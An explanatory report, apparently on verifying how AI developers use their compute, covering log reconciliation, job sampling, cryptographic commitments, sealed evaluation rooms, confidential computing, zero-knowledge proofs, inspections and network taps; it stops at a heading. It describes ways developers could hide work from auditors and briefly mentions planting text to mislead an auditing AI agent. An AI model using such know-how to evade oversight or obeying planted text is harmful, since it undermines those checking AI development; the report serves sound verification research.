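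Idle compute means chips that are switched off or not in use. It includes downtime, new racks that haven't started work, and working spares kept to replace failed chips. A training job that reaches 35% of its chips' peak speed still occupies those chips all the time, so low utilisation doesn't count as idle compute. The protocol also has to specify how to classify chips that sit reserved for twelve hours after a job crashes while engineers fix it. With 10,000 chips, that is 120,000 GPU-hours, which one company might log as research and another as idle.

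Dean and Larsen give an example of the finished disclosure, with figures that they invented for illustration:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer work fed back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is counted in addition to the 19%. Dean and Larsen appear to count that 2% as capabilities work, since they give capabilities a total of 66% in their summary of the same example. Rollouts and the company's own coding agents have no separate row because the scheme divides internal inference between capabilities and safety. Readers would need to know both rules to compare this table with another company's.

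The published report would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research. The company would draw them at random, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. Having the auditor make the draw would be better, because the company could otherwise repeat it until it got a flattering set.

### Reconciling the hours with the chips

The auditor's most basic test is whether the hours add up:

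logged GPU-hours + idle GPU-hours = number of chips × hours in the period

The number of chips comes from the stock audit, so the test is only as good as the count. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with 100,000 H100s, discloses its compute for two weeks, or 336 hours. It has 4,000 spare or stored chips, and both sides have agreed that unexplained hours may not exceed 1% of capacity, or 336,000 GPU-hours. The auditor finds the following:

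| | GPU-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (100,000 chips × 336 hours) | 33,600,000 | 100% |
| Logged jobs | 30,240,000 | 90% |
| Spare and stored chips | 1,344,000 | 4% |
| Downtime that repair or maintenance records support | 1,008,000 | 3% |
| Unexplained | 1,008,000 | 3% |

The unexplained hours are three times the tolerance. They are equivalent to 3,000 chips running for the whole two weeks.

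The company could make the table balance by calling the missing hours idle and publishing 10% instead of 7%. The auditor should refuse this, because if idle time is whatever remains after adding up the jobs, the equation always balances and can't detect missing hours. The company should have to support its idle hours with separate evidence, such as repair tickets, records of when a rack first went into service, or readings showing that the chips drew little power.

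In this case, the auditor learns that logging failed for 30 hours in one hall of the rented data centre, where 14,000 chips were working on the declared training run. The cloud company's records show that the chips stayed on that run, and the saved copies of the model from before and after the gap are the right number of training steps apart. That explains 420,000 GPU-hours. Another 180,000 went on jobs that had reserved chips but were still starting up and had no log entry yet. The remaining 408,000 GPU-hours, or 1.2% of capacity, are still over the tolerance.

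If the log doesn't account for some chip-hours, the auditor reports them as unresolved and looks at which chips they came from. Short gaps spread over the entire fleet probably mean the logging software is unreliable. If nearly all the missing hours belong to the same 1,200 or so chips, somebody may have been running a job outside the log. The building's electricity meter is too coarse to settle this, so the auditor would need readings from individual racks.

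A cautious protocol would count the unexplained hours as capabilities research. That would make little difference for this company if its declared share was 64%. But a company that declared 14.5% under a 15% cap would exceed the cap, at 15.7%, so it would have a strong reason to keep good logs.

### Sampling jobs and asking about them

The hours can add up even when the job labels are wrong. To test the labels, the auditor has to look at individual jobs, and should sample them in proportion to the compute they used.

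Suppose a log contains one training job of 96,000 GPU-hours and a million customer requests of a tenth of a GPU-hour each. An auditor who picked log entries at random would almost never pick the training job, although it used 49% of the compute. If the auditor instead picked GPU-hours at random and examined the job each one belonged to, each pick would have a 49% chance of leading to the training job. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample individual dollars instead of invoices.

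If a share q of the compute being sampled has the wrong label, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − q)^n. If a quarter of the compute in projects labelled as outside capabilities research was really capabilities work, an auditor making 30 draws from those projects would almost certainly pick at least one mislabelled job. If only 5% was, all 30 draws would miss it about 21% of the time.

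These figures assume that the auditor recognises every mislabelled job they examine. Mislabelled jobs are harder to spot than missing chips because a research project can look like several kinds of work at once. If the auditor recognised only half of the mislabelled jobs they examined, the 21% would rise to about 47%.

For each job in the sample, the auditor reads the code, checks which data and model it used, and asks the person who ran it what the experiment was for. The auditor can often learn more by tracing where the results went. If a project on the "other research" list produced a change that the company later merged into its main training code, the project probably belonged under capabilities. The auditor can check this in the code's history, which is harder to alter afterwards than a project description.

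This work requires a lot of access. The AI Futures Project lists several levels, ranging from public information only and answers to a fixed set of questions to employee-level access, a place inside the company, and network taps that observe traffic between machines. An auditor with only a questionnaire could do the arithmetic in the reconciliation but could not read the code, so could say very little about the labels.

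### Comparing the log with the bills

Bills are useful because they come from outside the company. If a cloud provider charged for two million GPU-hours and the log shows 1.7 million on that provider's chips, the auditor knows to look for the other 300,000 at that provider. An invoice from a provider that doesn't appear in the log would be a more serious finding.

Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus shows how much financial accounts can reveal about a company's use of compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, compute cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, of which $2.38 billion (at most 27%) went to serving paying customers. The article estimates that free access to Claude accounted for no more than $640 million, and training, research and internal use for at least $5.93 billion (66%). A year earlier,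 serving paying customers accounted for up to 44% of the total.

This is valuable information from a document in which false statements can be expensive. But the accounts don't separate safety research from capabilities research, and they cover six months at a time, so they could not show, for instance, whether Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run.

An activity's share of spending can also differ from its share of GPU-hours. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds what it has, and that this usually costs more per unit. Suppose a company uses 10 million GPU-hours for research at $2 each under a long contract, and 4 million to serve customers at a short-term price of $4. Research accounts for 71% of the GPU-hours but only 56% of the spending. If the company instead charged every hour at the average price, research would account for 71% of the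 spending too, even though the chips were used in the same way.

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost. It also uses four families of chips from different suppliers, so a dollar may buy quite different amounts of computing depending on the chip. To convert the 66% into a share of chip time, an auditor would need the price of each contract, the hours used on each type of chip and the rule for dividing shared costs.

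The contracts would help with the reconciliation, but an auditor has to read their terms to know what each payment shows. Nscale, a cloud company, bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, so its bills are decent evidence that the chips exist. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the chips, which means a minimum payment shows little beyond the payment itself. Because the prospectus also mentions deals without describing them, the auditor would need a complete list of suppliers from Anthropic.

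Outsiders with access to internal records can answer questions that they couldn't answer from the accounts. METR examined unpublished data at Anthropic and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in AI progress in late 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, which quotes the finding, points out that readers who can't see the data have to guess how far to believe the report. They would have to guess less about a compute disclosure that included a published method and error rate.

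### How much error would remain

In 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board listed compute allocation among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. Dean and Larsen are more cautious, arguing that their own baseline method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies much stronger reasons to misreport than they have today. A company that only publishes its compute shares has little to gain from reporting research under another category, but under a binding cap, doing so could let it train a better model than its competitors.

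They worry in particular about two weak points. One is compute outside the company's own records, such as work that a partner or supplier does on its own chips and passes back. The company's log can then match the company's chips exactly and still leave out research that it benefits from. The other is capabilities research that the company has classified as something else.

Both problems can arise without anyone lying. If a manager has to keep capabilities research below a limit, staff will tend to describe borderline projects as something else, and may believe their own descriptions. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state that the company isn't doing these things. A chief executive who has to sign such a statement would probably order some internal checks first. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could still deceive the auditor, or that staff could conspire without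 the leadership's knowledge.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to misreport. The figure comes from their analysis, and no trial audit has tested it. They also say they published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

A 6% error would be good enough for some purposes. In their example of a slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, the true figure after the change could be 26%, which is still clearly a reduction. They also estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by about a year. With the same error, the true figure under that cap could be 21%, which is 40% more research compute than the cap allows, and the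 delay would presumably be shorter.

Six percent is far too loose to rule out a single forbidden training run, as was the 5% gap in the chip count in the earlier example. This kind of disclosure is much better at showing where most of a company's effort goes than that something never happened.

### Telling safety research from capabilities research

Even an honest company and a competent auditor may disagree about what a project is for. Suppose researchers find a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably. This makes the model safer, because it is less likely to do something its users didn't want, and it also makes it a better product. Dean and Larsen's definition would count the project as capabilities research because it has some effect on capabilities. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from compute spent on work classed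 as something else.

That rule is workable for a report, but if it became the basis for a cap, useful safety research would compete with product development for the same limited allowance. A narrower definition would protect that research but make it easier for companies to relabel other work as safety research.

The AI Futures Project had taken a more pessimistic view in August. It expected regulators to find the distinction very difficult to draw, because companies know much more about their own research and most projects probably mix the two. It proposed requiring companies to spend minimum shares of their compute on serving outside customers and on "transparent" safety research, for example 70% and 25%, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. Companies could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

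Under this plan, the company would have to publish the results and code from the 25% of compute meant for safety research, with exceptions agreed beforehand for things like code that reveals a model's architecture. The auditor wouldn't have to judge whether the work was really safety research, because a company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the full cost while its competitors could use the results. Researchers could ask the auditor to approve further redactions, but the auditor would make sure that they still published any progress on capabilities.

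Auditors can check whether a company published a result much more easily than they can check why it ran the experiment. They would still need a log, because a company could publish a modest paper and attribute a huge number of GPU-hours to it. The rule would also need a deadline to preserve the incentive, since a company that publishes six months after an experiment has had six months to use the result alone.

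A more serious objection is that publication could make the safety research worse. Companies would avoid using their best models and production code in experiments they had to publish, so researchers might learn little about the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this trade-off. It would start with a minimum of about 5% for safety research, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement seemed to be working. Its main alternative is for auditors to confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capabilities insights it produced. This would protect secrets better, but it relies on the kind of judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

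The AI Futures Project's own modelling also doubles the effective share of compute for capabilities from 5% to 10%, because it assumes that safety research would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute. An audit error of six percentage points would exceed the entire 5% allowance. A limit this tight would need either a more accurate audit or other evidence, such as tests of how capable the company's newest models are.

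The 70% minimum for customers avoids the argument about research, but "customer" needs a definition too. An outside firm could pay for access, use the model to generate training data and sell that data back to the developer. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. The auditor would check both promises, partly by using the log field that records whether work feeds into training.

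Other proposals target different uses of compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute. This is probably the easiest proposal to audit, because safety and capabilities research count equally, but it also makes safety research an obvious target for cuts. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes identifying the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks, and encouraging companies to move resources away from them once they passed a threshold. Auditors would need a list of activities specific enough to apply to individual jobs.

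Companies could instead face a deployment lag, which would limit them to using older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months ago. The auditor could check a model's age from records, but would still have to decide whether a given task counted as AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (24 November 2026), elifland and romeo rate compute caps as about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Lifland points out that even with a lag, the auditor would have to account for all of the company's compute, because a newer model could be doing the research on unchecked chips.

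## Protecting model weights, code and customer data during an audit

An auditor who reads code, traces jobs and questions engineers will see a lot that has nothing to do with compute. This is a developer's best reason to limit access, but a developer could also use it as an excuse. The two sides therefore need to work out what each procedure could expose before they agree to it.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, data storage, outside access and management. An auditor counting chips would work mainly in the computing zone. Workload logs come from the job scheduler, which in NIST's model for supercomputers runs in the management zone, alongside the systems that control logins and network settings. An auditor who only wants the logs could therefore end up close to the information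 a hacker would most want.

| What an inspection could expose | Where the auditor might come across it | Who would gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Storage and the memory of running chips | Rival developers and states, which could use the model without training it; criminals, who could remove its safeguards |
| Algorithms and code | Code repositories, job settings, staff messages | Competitors, who could skip months of research |
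| Training data | Storage | Competitors, and copyright owners preparing a lawsuit |
| Customer records | Request logs and the memory of chips serving customers | Customers' competitors, foreign intelligence services, fraudsters |
| Site security | Floor plans, login systems, network diagrams | Thieves, hackers and saboteurs |

Theft of the weights would probably do the most damage, because the thief would get a finished model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A compute audit rarely needs to read the weights, and most checks don't require the text of customers' conversations, so the easiest way to protect both is usually to leave them out of the audit.

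For secrets that the audit can't avoid, the developer and auditor can choose from several protections. The table starts with the weakest.

| Protection | What it hides | What the auditor loses | Whom or what each side must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Covered equipment and rooms off the route | Any evidence behind the covers | The auditor trusts the developer about what it covered; the developer trusts the auditor not to deduce too much from the rest |
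| Cleared auditors | Everything, but only from outsiders | The freedom to publish the evidence | The developer trusts the auditors' discretion; outsiders trust their word |
| Information barrier | The raw measurement | The chance to examine the measurement for anything else | Both trust the same device |
| Commitment | Every record the auditor doesn't pick | Sight of the other records | Both trust the mathematics; the auditor also trusts the developer to write true records |
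| Sealed evaluation room | Everything except the agreed answer | The chance to follow up on something odd | Each trusts its own computer; both trust the wiring and the guards |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Everything except whether a statement is true | Answers to any other question | Both trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof |

### Managed access and cleared auditors

Managed access comes from arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that receives a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and remove papers before the inspectors enter a room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it isn't hiding a violation.

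In a data centre, the developer could cover servers whose design is unreleased, switch off screens and escort the auditor along a fixed route. If the covers had windows over the serial numbers, the auditor could still count the chips. Both sides would also agree in advance on what the auditor may ask, and the auditor would still choose which racks to see.

However, an auditor cannot tell by looking whether a cover hides a new cooling system or 72 undeclared chips. The auditor could ask for the rack's power reading, or the developer could let one member of the audit team look underneath. Managed access works fairly well for counting chips but much less well for checking what they are used for, because most of that evidence is in records rather than visible on a tour.

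Cleared auditors can see the secrets but are legally bound not to share them. The developer can add controls, such as background checks and company laptops that can't copy files. Direct access lets auditors read a training log and use their judgement to interpret it. Readers of the audit report have to take the finding on trust, since the auditors can't publish the log.

A secrecy duty also needs a court that can enforce it. A rival state might reward its inspector for reporting a developer's algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is a long study published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It considers inspectors and interviews quick to set up, but too unreliable and too great a security risk to be the only way of verifying an agreement between states. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*,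 suggests that the host could insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch each other.

### Information barriers

An information barrier measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer. Nuclear inspectors needed this to confirm that an object was a warhead without learning how it was built. Cankaya of MIRI describes a system called CIVET, which used jointly developed software to analyse radiation readings from warheads. It ran on simple hardware that both sides could check, and inspectors saw only "go" or "no-go".

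A barrier would work well for electricity readings in a compute audit. Harack and colleagues note that someone who samples a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from the AI model running on it, but aggregated readings don't carry the same risk. A sealed meter could take detailed readings and release only each hall's hourly total, or only whether that total stayed below a declared limit.

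Several yes-or-no answers can together reveal a figure almost exactly. An auditor who could keep changing the limit might ask whether a hall used more than 50 megawatts, then more than 25, and so on. Ten such questions would narrow a range of 100 megawatts to about 0.1 megawatts. The protocol should therefore set the questions in advance and limit how often the auditor may ask them.

It is also hard to build a device that both sides trust. The developer may worry that the meter contains a hidden transmitter, and the auditor may worry that it reports "below the limit" no matter what it measures. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One partial remedy is to build several identical devices and let the suspicious side choose which to install and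 which to take apart. British and Norwegian researchers tested a jointly built barrier in a series of exercises.

### Commitments

A commitment lets the developer keep the records that the auditor doesn't inspect private, while proving that it hasn't changed them since making the commitment. The auditor still sees the contents of any record it inspects. To make the commitment, the developer puts each record through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that gives the same one.

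Suppose the developer's workload log for October has a million entries. Each night, the developer sends the auditor the fingerprints of that day's entries and keeps the entries themselves. In November, the auditor picks 50 of the million at random. The developer hands over those 50 entries, and the auditor calculates their fingerprints again. One of them is a job that the developer has relabelled in the meantime (the fingerprints here are invented and shortened):

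| | Log entry | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Committed on 3 October | 512 H100s, 12 hours, training | 7c1e…a94f |
| Handed over in November | 512 H100s, 12 hours, serving customers | d208…3b61 |

If the fingerprints don't match, the auditor knows that the entry has changed. If the developer has deleted an entry, it can't produce any text for that fingerprint, and the auditor should treat this as a failure too.

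The auditor can only find an altered entry by picking it, so the odds work as they did for mislabelled jobs. With 50 picks, the chance of finding at least one is 99.5% if the developer altered 10% of the entries, 92% if it altered 5%, and 39% if it altered 1%. A 95% chance in the 1% case would take about 300 picks, as in the chip count. The auditor must also pick the entries after receiving the fingerprints, in a way the developer can't predict.

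The developer needs to attach a secret random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint. Log entries are short and follow a pattern, so without the random number the auditor could try every plausible combination of chips, hours and label until one matched the fingerprint. The developer reveals the random numbers only for the entries the auditor picks.

The developer can also send one fingerprint for the whole month instead of a million. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until one remains, which produces a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that a particular entry belongs to the set, the developer then has to supply only about 20 intermediate fingerprints.

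A commitment doesn't show whether a log entry was true. If the developer wrote "serving customers" on 3 October while the chips were training a model, the fingerprint will match. The auditor still needs to compare the log with evidence from outside it, such as cloud bills.

### The sealed evaluation room

Reading 50 log entries may be harmless, but checking a training job could require its code, data and weights. Cankaya proposes doing this inside a small isolated computer room in the developer's own data centre, where the auditor never sees the material. He calls his design a working draft and asks experts to point out what it gets wrong. A check would go as follows:

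1. The auditor sends in a list of randomly chosen fingerprints over a one-way connection.
2. The developer supplies the records that match them.
3. At least three separate computer systems receive the same records. The developer trusts one, the auditor trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
4. Each system checks the fingerprints, repeats the declared computation and applies the agreed rules.
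5. The room releases an answer only if the systems agree, and both sides see exactly what comes out.

Releasing an output only when all three computers agree removes the need for a device that everyone trusts. If the auditor's computer put part of the model's code in its output, that output would differ from the others and wouldn't leave the room. If the developer's computer approved a forbidden job, the auditor's would give a different answer. However, all three must give exactly the same answer when nobody is cheating, which is difficult because AI chips round numbers in slightly different ways.

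A disagreement can leak information. If the auditor's computer were programmed to give a wrong answer whenever a model was a mixture of experts, the failed check would reveal that part of the design. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree on a maximum rate of faults. Twenty faults could reveal the answers to about 20 yes-or-no questions, which is far too little information to steal the weights but possibly enough to learn something useful about the architecture.

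The auditor also can't explore the evidence freely. An engineer reading a log might notice an odd file name and ask about it, but the sealed room runs only the queries that someone has programmed. Cankaya suggests letting an AI agent read the records inside the room. In one scheme he cites, the agent may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". An agent could help with job labels, which depend on a project's purpose, but the developer could plant text in the files to mislead it.

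### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep one party's code and data secret from others, including the owner of the machine. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, about the software it is running. An auditor can then send a test to the protected area and receive the result without seeing the developer's data.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this to fine-tuning. The auditor's software loads a saved state of the model into the protected area and checks it against recorded fingerprints. It then repeats one block of training, checks whether the results match within a set tolerance, and outputs "pass" or "fail".

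Harack and colleagues want to extend this to everything a data centre computes. They describe an ideal that they call verifiable confidential computing, in which nobody can see what a developer computed but the developer can later prove exactly what it did. They don't know of any system that achieves this, and propose two ways to get close:

| | Confidential computing on the AI chips | Commitments from the network |
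|---|---|---|
| What produces the fingerprints | Security features already built into some leading chips | New devices that observe traffic between groups of chips |
| Main advantage | Quick to introduce on chips that have the features | Uses simpler hardware that both sides can inspect |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the chips can withstand a skilled state attacker | Cost, speed and difficulty at full scale |

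After that, the two approaches work the same way. The developer sends encrypted records to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. The auditor sends its tests there too, and can keep them secret so that the developer can't prepare for them. The centre checks the records against the earlier fingerprints, runs the tests, releases the results and deletes the data. Harack and colleagues suggest running both approaches at once, so that a flaw in one doesn't ruin the whole check.

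In a stricter version, the hardware encrypts a new model with keys from both sides, so the developer can't use the model until the auditor hands over its key. States might accept this in a treaty, but a company would be much more reluctant to let an auditor block access to a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, especially if a software fault could delay the release.

The H100s in the earlier example support confidential computing, but Nvidia didn't design that generation to resist sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious limitation for an audit, because the people with physical access to the chips work for the developer. Scher and Thiergart thought that using confidential computing to confirm that a developer trained, tested and deployed the same model was one to four years away. They were unsure whether existing chips could be made secure enough.

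Cankaya objects that confidential computing also requires trust in the chipmaker and its suppliers. He doesn't expect rival states to have that trust, and his design keeps even encrypted data inside the developer's building. For a commercial audit under one country's laws, trusting Nvidia may be acceptable. A neutral data centre would also be an attractive target, because it holds several developers' secrets in one place.

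### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a standard illustration, a developer wants to prove to a colour-blind auditor that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The auditor hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A developer who was guessing would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the auditor can therefore be confident that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

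With AI, the secret information might be a model's weights, and the statement might be that the committed model produced a certain answer. The auditor relies on a mathematical proof instead of a trusted room, so no device belonging to the auditor ever handles the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems by whether they prove a model's answers, individual training steps, or some property of the training.

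With one proof of the last kind, a developer can prove that its finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by the auditor. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps, which is an advantage for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops a proof of this type for language models. It would be little use for checking training compute, because two models with the same score could have taken very different amounts of compute to train.

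Proving the training itself is much harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that training runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and is orders of magnitude more complex than producing an answer. Cankaya and Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, give these figures for existing systems:

| System | What it proved | Model size | Proving time |
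|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One run of a model | 81 million parameters | About an hour on 128 processor cores |
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| VeriLoRA | One step of a limited form of fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds on one A100 |

A large training run can take a million steps on a model many times this size. In 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a whole run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion to prove.

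Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 that a different design could reduce the extra cost during training to 2–10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. The developer would commit to the training recipe, data and starting weights, then to selected intermediate results during training. A device on the network would record fingerprints of the traffic between machines. The auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would rerun only those steps and prove that a sample of the calculations was correct. With 4,605 samples, an error affecting 1% of the results would almost certainly be detected.

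Their design keeps a running count of FLOP, and the proof would fail if a step took the total over a declared limit. This would test a claim about training compute directly. They think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months.

The 2 to 10% overhead is an estimate, and nobody has built the full system. Most of the overhead comes from making the chips give exactly the same result every time. The researchers report that this slowed a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. Larger runs often split each layer across several chips, and making that exactly repeatable with current software would reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64 to 89%.

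The design also doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training at several sites, all of which matter for today's largest models. The researchers consider the backward pass their biggest risk, and say that nobody has proved one for a model with even a million parameters. They presumably mean in the arithmetic that chips use, since they also cite earlier systems that proved training steps for larger models in a simplified form. If proving the backward pass turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

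Proofs are closer to practical for spot checks on customer requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If every proof succeeded, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Almost 5 million of the 17 billion daily requests in his example could still break the rules within that limit. A much larger model would need more chips to produce the same number of proofs.

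### Whole-lab inspection

This work may be unnecessary if the two sides are willing to reveal some secrets. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read staff messages, work logs, code repositories and compute records, but not change anything. They could also question employees and use AI to search the files.

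Choussat and Khoja, both at the Center for AI Safety, point out that privacy-preserving tools aren't ready to withstand a hostile state, so a slowdown that depends on them might have to wait for years. This is a strong point, because the most complete designs for these tools are still drafts and estimates, while inspectors could start as soon as governments agreed. Human inspectors can also judge what a research project is for, which is very difficult to turn into a check that runs in a sealed room.

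They also argue in an AI Frontiers essay that most AI companies already collect the evidence by recording employees' screens and keystrokes and keeping logs of experiments, so giving inspectors access would largely be a matter of sharing permissions. Using that access would probably be harder than getting it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was expensive and left doubts even though it covered only one incident, and whole-lab inspectors would have to follow an entire company every day.

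One argument for allowing inspections despite concerns about secrecy is that states can already steal most of what inspectors would see. Employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems, and a government can bribe insiders, hack networks or tamper with hardware before delivery. If a rival will get the secrets anyway, an inspection reveals little new and provides valuable evidence.

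Companies could lose more secrets to inspectors than to spies. A spy may get only some of the files, often late and without knowing which experiments mattered, while an inspector could see the failures as well as the successes and ask the engineers to explain them. The company with the best methods would lose the most, even if both countries opened their companies on equal terms. Leaks from inspectors could also spread secrets much further, to smaller competitors that may be unable to steal what a capable state can. Companies would be more likely to accept inspections if all their competitors had to accept them too and the inspectors had no access to weights.

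Customers have a different complaint because nobody consulted them. The essay discusses companies' trade secrets in detail but barely covers customer data. A hospital or defence contractor would be unlikely to let a foreign official read its prompts just because hackers might read them anyway. The protocol could limit inspectors to seeing account names, models and token counts. This would make research disguised as customer use harder to find, so inspectors might still need to examine the most suspicious accounts in a sealed room or leave them to an auditor from the customer's own country.

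States would worry most about military uses of AI and about sabotage. Choussat and Khoja say that if either country refused or withdrew access, the other could still slow that country's progress with export controls, attacks on suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. But inspectors who had spent a year inside a data centre would know where such an attack would do the most damage. A government that took this threat seriously would have good reason to keep inspectors out, or at least away from network diagrams and cooling controls.

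A historical example from nuclear arms control supports giving auditors limited access. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

Inspectors can only watch the companies they know about. Choussat and Khoja would use chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to look for hidden projects, so whole-lab inspection has the same gaps as a chip count. Within a known company, though, inspection would probably detect more than any other method available today.

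Whole-lab inspection makes the most sense in an emergency, when a government fears an uncontrolled AI project more than it fears espionage. It is also much easier to accept within one country, where inspectors can be citizens with security clearances and courts can punish leaks. It would expose far more than an auditor needs for a routine chip count or a check of one training run. Choussat and Khoja expect countries to use the time gained from a slowdown to develop better verification technology, which could reduce what later inspectors see, though the first inspectors would still know what they had learned.

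## Combining hardware evidence with software evidence

A log entry might record that 512 H100s spent 12 hours serving customers. A cryptographic commitment to the entry would reveal later changes, but not whether it was true to begin with. Software evidence like this gives the purpose of a job, but it comes from the company under audit. The auditor can check it against hardware evidence, such as the current a chip draws, which is much harder to invent but reveals little about purpose. For example, the two would contradict each other if a job was labelled "serving customers" but the chips' current looked like training.

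### Attestation

In attestation, a chip reports on its own identity and software. The auditor sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip adds the number to a report on its state and signs the report with a private key stored in the chip. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the report with the values for approved software. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old report as a current one. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential computing, describes how an Nvidia Hopper GPU uses such a report to show that it is genuine and running in confidential mode.

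A server's main processor produces a similar report, and the auditor needs both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) explains that a Blackwell GPU releases its encryption keys only after these checks succeed, and that a system with several GPUs also encrypts the links between them. As recently as April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) listed the lack of support for jobs on several GPUs as the main limitation. But the August paper doesn't show that attestation works across a training run on 50,000 chips.

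Serving customers is only slightly slower. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

Attestation covers the software a machine loads at launch, but the same approved training program can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, so the auditor also needs to know which code, data and settings the job used. An attestation report is only as reliable as the hardware that signs it. *PAL\*M* (2026), which extends attestation to properties of AI models, assumes that the GPU is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks, such as swapping one GPU for another.

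### Network taps and link limits

A network tap copies the traffic that passes through a cable. For optical fibre, the tap can be a splitter that sends part of the light down a second strand. Taps are common outside AI. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp traffic on its exchange network.

A tap where the data centre connects to the outside world can copy customers' requests, the model's answers and any files that go in or out. A tap between servers can also copy the numbers that chips exchange during training, but these links carry far more data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a tap for the outside connection that sends the auditor only fingerprints of the traffic. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers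 for a few months.

The tap would make it hard to get a hidden job's results out of the building without leaving a record that the developer might later have to explain, though it wouldn't directly prevent the job.

Limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips could make it impractical to train a large model across several groups, while hardly affecting service to customers. Suppose each group has 512 H100s and can send only one gigabit per second to the others. To train a trillion-parameter model together, the groups would have to exchange updates after every step. At two bytes per parameter, each full set of updates is two terabytes and would take about 4.4 hours to send. The 90-day run in the earlier example had 1.1 million steps, so sending all its updates would take more than 500 years. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token of an answer to a customer is sent with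 about 200 bytes of packaging, so the same link could carry around 600,000 tokens per second.

Limiting the links between groups also leaves gaps. A single group could still train a model, although at the training speed assumed earlier it would need about 565 days to do 10^25 FLOP. Some training methods exchange updates less often, so the limit needs a generous margin. Reinforcement learning rollouts, like other inference, could continue inside each group. The auditor also has to make sure no other cables connect the groups.

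### Power sensors

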